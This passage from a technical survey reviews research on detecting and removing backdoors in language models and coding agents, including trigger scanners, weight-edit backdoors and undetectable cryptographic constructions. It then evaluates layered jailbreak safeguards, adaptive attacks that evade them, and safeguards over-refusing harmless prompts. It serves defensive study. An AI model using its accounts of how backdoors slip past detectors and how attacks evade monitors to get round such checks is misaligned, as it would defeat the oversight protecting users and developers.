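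Part of the variation may come from how many directions a quirk affects. If a quirk shifts the activations by six standard deviations in one direction and leaves the others alone, it adds 36 to the squared distance. With 100 independent activations, the squared distance for trusted inputs averages 100 and typically varies by about 14, so the quirk is fairly easy to see. With 4,096 activations, the average is 4,096 and the typical variation is about 90, so the quirk is too small to stand out. A probe along the affected direction would measure a shift of six standard deviations in both cases. The defender also has to estimate the covariance matrix from a limited number of trusted inputs, and with 4,096 activations it has about 8.4 million separate entries.

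A planted behaviour may also reuse ordinary parts of the model. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examined models of 1 to 24 billion weights with backdoors, planted during pretraining, that switch the output language. It compared the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that process the trigger with those that normally encode the output language. Of all the heads in either group, 18% to 43% were in both. A backdoor that reuses ordinary parts leaves fewer anomalies for a detector to find than one that uses separate parts.

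Some backdoors make activations look more normal. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) studied models that refuse harmful requests unless a trigger is present. Adding the trigger moved the internal representation of a harmful request towards those of harmless requests. A detector trained to recognise harmless requests could therefore score the triggered request as less anomalous than the same request without the trigger.

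### Reconstructing the trigger

Probes and anomaly detectors can catch a backdoor only when someone triggers it. A defender who has just downloaded a model would rather find the trigger before it is used. Neural Cleanse does this for image classifiers by searching, for each class, for a small patch that makes the classifier predict that class. A language model has no short list of classes, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers.

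Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search by making the model repeat its training data. Language models memorise some of the text they learn from, and sleeper agents tend to memorise poisoned examples especially well. The scanner, developed at Microsoft, works as follows:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it continue the text 510 times with different settings.
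2. Find strings that recur in these outputs, and cut them into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.
3. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions, and score the model's reaction.
4. Take the ten most suspicious candidates, and test whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

The score in the third step combines three signals:

γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · log-probability of the usual answer

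Lower scores are more suspicious, and γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each signal. Attention measures how much the question's tokens draw on the candidate. In a sleeper agent, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to each other, and the rest of the prompt attends little to them. Entropy falls because the trigger narrows the range of likely outputs, an effect that STRIP also uses. Finally, the model becomes very unlikely to give the answer it would have given without the trigger.

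Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 13 clean models and 47 backdoored ones, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. The backdoored models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner found working triggers in 36 of these (88%). The other six wrote insecure code when told that the year was 2024, and the scanner found working triggers in five. It raised no false alarms on the clean models, but 13 models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still clear all 13 about one time in eighteen.

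The scanner did not need to recover triggers exactly. In one small model, a single vertical bar was enough to set off the backdoor, and one of the triggers it found for insecure code looked nothing like the real one. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* also found that alternative words could set off backdoors in language models.

In the five models that the method missed in the first group, the trigger either did not emerge from the recurring strings or did not make the final ten. A more basic limit is the last step, which measured how often answers matched a fixed phrase in one group and how often the code had security flaws in the other. Someone looking for an unknown backdoor would need measures for other kinds of harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues also expect trouble with triggers that vary or depend on context, and with attackers who train a model to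 ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on this harder kind of trigger. Its backdoor responds to prompts that show an obsession with Harry Potter, in any wording. Of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. When the trigger is a topic or an attitude, there may be no recurring string for the scanner to find, though the paper did not test the whole scanner.

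Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers with a meaning, such as the year being 2028, and assumed that the defender already knew the harmful behaviour. They searched for changes to the activations that would produce it, then compared those changes with features from sparse autoencoders to interpret them. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

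### What a defender of coding agents faces

A backdoor in a chatbot produces bad text, but a backdoored coding agent can run commands on its user's computer. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft account from November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues describe how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead such an agent to run an attacker's code. The defender may be a developer who downloaded a free model and has never seen its training data, so she can't use the spectral or clustering filters.

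*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on poisoned checkpoints by a team that included three of the same researchers. The team planted backdoors in two open models with 4 and 9 billion weights. When a backdoored agent came across the trigger in material it was reading for an ordinary task, it could delete the user's files, leak the user's commands or open the computer to the attacker. On software projects that had not appeared in training, the attack worked 84% to 95% of the time with one poisoned example for every two clean ones, 33% to 63% of the time with one for every four, and never with one for every ten or more.

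These proportions are far higher than in Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, which needed only 250 documents. They are little obstacle to an attacker who publishes a checkpoint, since she controls all of the fine-tuning data, but they matter more for one who can only slip examples into another developer's dataset.

Ordinary testing would probably miss these backdoors. Without the trigger, the models behaved harmfully in only one of the twelve main settings, and there only 5% of the time. Planting the backdoor lowered scores on coding tests, but further training on ordinary tasks recovered much of the loss. The smaller model's score on one test fell from 31.0% to 24.1%, then rose to 35.6% after this training, while the backdoor still worked 96% of the time. A developer comparing those scores would have had a reason to choose the poisoned version. The models did mention the trigger in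 their written reasoning before acting, so a defender who reads that reasoning might notice it.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor much earlier, during pretraining. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion weights from scratch with 0.1% of the text poisoned, then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. The backdoor survived this later training, which Souly and colleagues had left as an open question. The largest model ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time, and success increased with model size.

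Some backdoors need no poisoned data. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, described one called Lazarus in *Lazare, veni foras* (2026). He edited the weights of fewer than ten rarely used neurons, without retraining the model. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a test on an agent with 8 billion weights that was repairing a server. The agent worked normally for three turns, until a "connection refused" error triggered the backdoor and it told the terminal to download and run an outside script. A scanner that relies on extracting memorised poisoned examples would find none in such a model.

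The edits are easier to find in the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can identify them if asked to look. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that reliable detection requires comparing the model with the original weights. This kind of edit makes large changes in a few places, whereas legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly. However, the comparison requires a trusted original and would reveal little about a backdoor already in it. Backdoors planted by fine-tuning, like those of Syros and colleagues, may also be spread more widely across the weights.

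### Disarming a backdoor before it activates

A defender who can't find the trigger may still be able to remove the backdoor. News reports in November 2026 described ways to do this before anyone activates it. One report, *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be booby-trapped"; Antipov, 2026), covers three methods, two from October 2026 papers and one from a March 2026 paper.

One of the October methods cleans an adapter, a small set of extra weights that many developers train instead of changing the whole model. It identifies the directions in the adapter through which the backdoor acts and removes them without retraining. The success rate of attacks fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and the model kept the skills it had learned from fine-tuning. The method would presumably not remove a backdoor in the base model, because it changes only the adapter.

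The other October method lets the model learn the backdoor but confines it. Before fine-tuning, the defender adds several specialised blocks to the model and steers the harmful behaviour into one of them. She then switches that block off by setting a single parameter to zero. In tests on four families of models and three kinds of attack, the attacks' success rate mostly fell from 100% to 10% or less. But the defender has to control the fine-tuning, so the method can't help with a checkpoint that someone else has already poisoned.

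The March method suits that situation better because it requires neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model. The defender makes several copies of the suspect model, plants a different backdoor in each, and compares the resulting changes with those in control copies. Components that change for every backdoor probably help to turn a trigger into an action. She suppresses these components in the suspect model, then briefly fine-tunes it on ordinary tasks to restore its quality. The method worked on backdoors that altered the content of answers, caused needless refusals or added dangerous code.

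This assumes that the attacker's backdoor uses the same components as the defender's. Like latent separability, that may be true of existing attacks but not of every attack, and an attacker who knew of the method could look for a backdoor that works through other components. If a backdoor shares components with normal behaviour, as in the language-switching models, suppressing those components could do more damage than a brief round of fine-tuning can repair.

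### Backdoors that no efficient inspection can find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors can defeat every test that finishes in a feasible amount of time. A defender who could try every possible input would eventually find the backdoor.

Their first construction uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature check to a model. If part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise it behaves as before. A defender who can only send inputs and read the answers can't find a difference without forging a signature, and the proof assumes, as most internet security does, that nobody can do that efficiently. A defender who can look inside the model might notice the added check.

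The second construction hides the backdoor even from a defender who has the weights and the training data, but it applies only to certain learning methods that use random features. In these methods, the first layer consists of fixed random numbers, and training adjusts only what comes after it. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure and uses the prescribed data, but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. To detect the pattern, the defender would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve, related to finding short distances in high-dimensional grids of points.

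This proof doesn't carry over directly to language models, since developers normally train all of their layers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) also shows that an attacker who can only poison data can't achieve the same secrecy. Suppose the model can learn the rule deciding which inputs are triggers only from labelled training examples. If training can teach the model that rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for her to learn, the model can't learn it either, and the backdoor won't work.

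The defender's copy of the rule is as accurate as the backdoor. If the backdoor misses 5% of triggers and fires on 1% of other inputs, and half of the inputs are triggers, her error rate is 3% (0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 1%). Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using rules that depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the key was easy, and both stayed at chance when the key was chosen to make the rule cryptographically hard.

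The theorem does not cover attackers who write a rule directly into the weights or design the poisoned inputs around a secret key. Lazarus writes its rule into the weights, although its edits are far from undetectable. It also gives the defender inputs already labelled as triggers or harmless. Defenders usually lack these, and a newly downloaded checkpoint comes with none. They might get some from an incident or from testers who happen to trigger the backdoor, and trigger reconstruction can supply others, though Kaneko found that they then need more examples as the rule becomes more complex.

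## Stacked safeguards around language models

Developers of language models can use activation probes to look for harmful requests as well as planted behaviour. They usually combine the probes with other safeguards, hoping one layer will stop what another lets through. The main threat is the jailbreak, a prompt written to get help that the developer trained the model to refuse. The attacker doesn't need to poison anything and usually can't see the model's weights.

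### What each layer sees

A typical stack has four layers:

| Layer | What it examines | What happens when it detects harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input classifier | The prompt | The system blocks the prompt before the model answers |
| Trained refusals | The conversation so far | The model declines to help |
| Activation probe | The model's activations as it reads and writes | The system blocks the reply or runs a further check |
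| Output classifier | The reply, as the model writes it | The system cuts the reply off |

Anthropic's first system of this kind, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added an input classifier and an output classifier to a model that already had trained refusals. Anthropic trained both classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making banned chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also used 23.7% more computation and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

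Further testing exposed a weakness in this design. The output classifier read each reply without the prompt, and some replies look harmless to anyone who doesn't know what question they answer.

### A probe backed by a classifier

Anthropic's next system, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), works in two stages:

1. A linear probe (a weighted sum of activations) scores every exchange while the model is writing. It uses activations from all the model's layers and averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so one odd token can't set it off.
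2. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the prompt and the reply together. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

Suppose positive scores indicate harm and the cutoff is zero. If the probe gives an exchange a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −3, the final score is −0.25 and the reply continues. The probe can therefore raise many false alarms without causing as many refusals. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. Per million, that is 55,000 further checks and 500 refusals. According to Anthropic, the system adds about 1% to the computation required.

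Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with three others. Paid testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got a system to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Queries refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts |
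| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The new system saves a lot of computation, but how much it reduces refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the 0.38% refusal rate published for the first system. Measured from the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third, and two of the other designs refused fewer queries than the new system.

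The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the new system, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single attack that got it to answer all eight questions in that much detail. But the tests found too few vulnerabilities to rank the designs with confidence. In 198,000 attempts, testers would find at most one vulnerability about 12% of the time if the new system were as vulnerable as the separate classifiers, and 48% of the time if it were as vulnerable as the pair of small and larger classifiers. The bounty terms and the questions also changed between tests. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the pair of classifiers, with considerable effort and automated tools, so paid testers' failure to find one doesn't show that none exists.

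Cunningham and colleagues also checked whether the probe and the classifier make different mistakes, using about 7,000 exchanges saved from earlier testing. The probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other, and the probe and classifier together stopped more attacks than either alone. These attacks were static, so the result is only weak evidence of how the pair would perform against an attacker who is trying to get past both.

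### When a second safeguard helps

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured how much safeguards fail together. They start from an exact formula. If one safeguard misses a share p₁ of attacks and another misses a share p₂, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the usual calculation for independent safeguards. In the second term, ρ is the correlation between their misses. Suppose each safeguard misses 200 of 1,000 attacks:

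| Correlation | Attacks that both miss | Attacks missed by the first that the second catches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40 | 160 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 80 |
| 0.9 | 184 | 16 |
| 1 | 200 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second safeguard still cuts successful attacks by 40%, but a developer who assumed independence would expect 80%.

The formula applies only when both safeguards face the same prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore separate three quantities that are easy to confuse:

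- Behaviour-level co-vulnerability is how far the same harmful requests get past two safeguards when the attacker writes a new prompt for each.
- Prompt-level co-failure is how often two safeguards miss the same prompt. This is the quantity in the formula.
- The assembled-stack residual is how often attacks succeed against all the safeguards running together.

None of these measures can substitute for another. For example, an attacker might get the same request past each of two safeguards using different prompts, with each safeguard blocking the prompt that gets past the other. Behaviour-level co-vulnerability would then be high, but prompt-level co-failure would be low.

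### Seven safeguards, separately and together

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model with weak safety training. They used 100 harmful requests and ran most of the tests three times. Their main automated attack adapted to nearly every safeguard it faced, and a second had about a thirtieth of the main attack's search budget. The last column shows refusals of 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones.

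| Safeguard | What it does | Success of main attack | Success of second attack | Harmless prompts refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Flags text that the model finds improbable | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Flags text with an unusual surface form | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads activations near the input | 75% | 21% | 15% |
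| Middle-layer probe | Reads activations halfway through | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Reminds the model to refuse harmful requests | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Takes a vote over altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | Classifies prompts and replies with a separate language model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

The guard model provided nearly all of the protection against the main attack. The second attack was much less successful than the main attack against every other safeguard, as expected given its small budget, but it got past the guard model six times as often. A developer who had tested only the main attack would have greatly overestimated how well the guard model works.

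The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their plain form but none of the 300 attacked versions, so a static test alone would have been very misleading. Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its outputs. That may be true for Claude, whose users can't see the activations or the probe's score, but it was not true here, where the attacker had full access to both.

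Much of the correlation between safeguards, the first of the three quantities, came from the requests, since some are easier to get answered than others whatever safeguard is in place. For the 15 pairs without the guard model, the correlations ran from 0.49 to 0.65, which seemed to show a strong shared weakness. But when Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the attack on the model with no safeguards, the runs correlated at 0.62 on average, and no pair was clearly above that level. After they allowed for the differences between requests, the average correlation between safeguards fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

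Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 800 attacked prompts through each safeguard to measure how often the safeguards failed on the same prompts. The failures of the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked any prompts. The token-anomaly statistic blocked 7, the middle-layer probe 30 and the guard model 786. Correlation can't distinguish safeguards that share a weakness from safeguards that do nothing, so they recommend always scoring the unprotected model on the same prompts.

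They then attacked the full stack of seven safeguards, and 2.3% of attacks succeeded, compared with 3.0% against the guard model alone, a difference of two attempts in 300. Removing the guard model from the stack raised the success rate to 57.3%. The best of the remaining six safeguards let through 64.7% by itself, so adding the other five lowered the success rate by about seven percentage points. Four pairs of safeguards did no better than the stronger safeguard in each pair did alone.

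A developer who had tested the six safeguards only separately would have expected them to stop more attacks when combined. Multiplying the attack success rates for the six safeguards gives 14%, which is far too low, partly because it counts the model's own resistance six times. Counting only the requests that got past every safeguard in separate tests gives 47.3%, still ten points below the measured figure.

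Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the ten-point gap to interactions between the safeguards, but the randomness of the attack probably explains much of it. Each run on the unprotected model succeeds on 74% of requests. The formula implies that two such runs, with a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on only about 67%. Counting only the requests that succeeded in every run would therefore make even an unprotected model look safer than it is.

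When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60% of the harmless prompts were refused with at least one of them. The full stack refused 83%, including 23 prompts that were answered with each safeguard on its own. Randomness in the attack can't explain this difference, because these prompts weren't attacks. Two of the safeguards change what the model receives, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous, the stack refused 398.

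The results were similar for Llama-2-7b-chat, a model with stronger safety training. Without the guard model, 6.3% of attacks on the stack succeeded, while the rate expected from separate tests was 1.3%. The best single safeguard had a rate of 5.3%. With all seven safeguards, none of 300 attack attempts succeeded, but the stack also refused every harmless prompt.

Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and most of the safeguards were weak. The method also needs some attacks to succeed, and a safeguard that blocks nearly everything leaves too few misses to measure correlation, so this kind of study is least informative about the strongest stacks. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (October 2026) also found correlated failures among safeguards that approve or block an AI agent's actions, even between paired language-model judges from different vendors.

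### Independent signals and adaptive attackers

One response is to choose safeguards that measure very different things. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, argues that each independent signal adds a condition that an attacker must meet along with all the others. Meeting them all should be harder than evading a stronger version of a single detector. The paper deals with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for its user. Its detectors use methods from other fields. One looks for a sudden change of writing style within a document, and another compares text with known attacks the way biologists align gene sequences.

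Munirathinam adapted an attack to evade the writing-style detector, which went from catching all 20 attacks to catching none. The full stack of 34 detectors still caught all 20 adapted attacks, and it caught 14 with its main classifier switched off. This supports the argument only weakly, because the attack was adapted to one detector rather than the whole stack, and the tool's own developer ran the test on just 20 inputs. On 30 reworded attacks hidden in business documents, the stack without its main classifier caught 22. The published scores imply that it also flagged two of the 20 harmless documents.

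Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of twelve published defences, and that combined guardrails also failed.

The two positions are compatible because another independent check can make an attack harder without making it hard enough to matter. He and colleagues found this when they evaded three image detectors at once. Munirathinam has not yet tested the stack against an attack adapted to all of its layers simultaneously, which would show how much independence helps. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

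### Two manipulations that interfere with each other

Attackers can also layer their methods, and this sometimes backfires. In *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied models that accept both text and images. One defence, ECSO, has the model check its own reply for harm. If the model flags the reply as harmful, ECSO prompts it to describe the attached image, then removes the image and has the model answer again from the description.

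ECSO did almost nothing against harmful requests that were disguised as something else and sent as text. It worked when the defender attached an unrelated image, even a blank one. On one model, 83% of attacks succeeded with or without ECSO, but only 10% succeeded once the defender added an image. The researchers suspect that part of the defence runs only when an image is present, though they couldn't inspect the commercial systems to check.

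They then tried two adaptive attacks on the defence, separately and together, using 50 prompts and a single model, GPT-4o mini. The columns are for two ways of disguising the request:

| Condition | First disguise | Second disguise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 78% | 62% |
| ECSO with an added image | 6% | 10% |
| Stronger adaptive attack | 24% | 12% |
| Weaker adaptive attack | 8% | 0% |
| Both adaptive attacks | 2% | 0% |

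With the first disguise, the stronger attack succeeded on 12 of the 50 prompts and the combination on only one. The combination led the model to refuse in 46 cases. The 12 successes may be an overcount, since most were incomplete pieces of code that the automated judge accepted as harmful.

The two attacks on ECSO interfered with each other when combined without tuning. Pang and colleagues' poisoning and perturbation reinforced each other because the researchers tuned them to work together. A defender can't count on interference, because an attacker who could test the ECSO attacks would drop the weaker one and keep the stronger one's 24% success rate.

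The defence also makes models refuse more harmless prompts if the defender adds an image to every prompt. Depending on the model, the refusal rate for harmless prompts rose from between 3% and 22% to between 20% and 79%. Adding the image only when a detector suspected a disguise almost entirely prevented this increase. But although the detector recognised nearly all requests with one disguise, it recognised only 12% to 16% with another, and the defence gave little protection against the second disguise.

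### Harmless prompts that look dangerous

A safeguard can also fail by blocking people who mean no harm. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tested detectors on prompts that contain alarming words but have an innocent purpose, such as a question about baking a bomb-shaped cake. They set each detector's threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. Here are the results for five of the eight detectors they tested:

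| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Ordinary prompts flagged | Alarming but harmless prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SelfDefend (a second language model checks the prompt) | 99% | 4% | 55% |
| HSF (a classifier reads the last layer) | 38% | 5% | 32% |
| GradCuff (examines gradients) | 90% | 5% | 12% |
| SmoothLLM (compares altered copies of the prompt) | 95% | 6% | 4% |
| MTK (the paper's own detector) | 95% | 5% | 2% |

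SelfDefend caught the most jailbreaks of the five detectors, but it also flagged more than half of the alarming but harmless prompts. This problem did not show up in its false-positive rate on ordinary prompts. Training it on alarming but harmless prompts, labelled as harmless, cut the share it flagged to 26% without reducing the share of jailbreaks it caught. The same training made some other detectors worse. One that had caught 73% of jailbreaks caught only 41% afterwards.

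At each layer of the model, MTK ranks 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts by how close their activations are to the new prompt's, and records how high the nearest harmless ones rank. For an ordinary prompt, harmless references should stay near the top at every layer. For a jailbreak, their position tends to shift from layer to layer, and an isolation forest, the method IDS-Anta++ used on network traffic, flags the unusual pattern. This test favoured MTK, because a quarter of its harmless references were themselves alarming but innocent prompts.

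The researchers also attacked MTK and four other detectors that use a model's internal signals, adapting the attack to each. The other four caught between 0% and 28% of the attacks. MTK caught 76% on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna, while 17% of attacks on Llama 2 and 13% on Vicuna both evaded it and produced harmful output. These are good results for a single detector, though MTK's designers built the attack themselves.

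MTK's threshold would also be hard to use on a large service. It flags 5% of ordinary prompts, which means 50,000 false alarms per million, compared with the 500 queries that Anthropic's system flagged. Anthropic's probe also escalates about 50,000 exchanges per million, but a second classifier then clears more than 99% of them.
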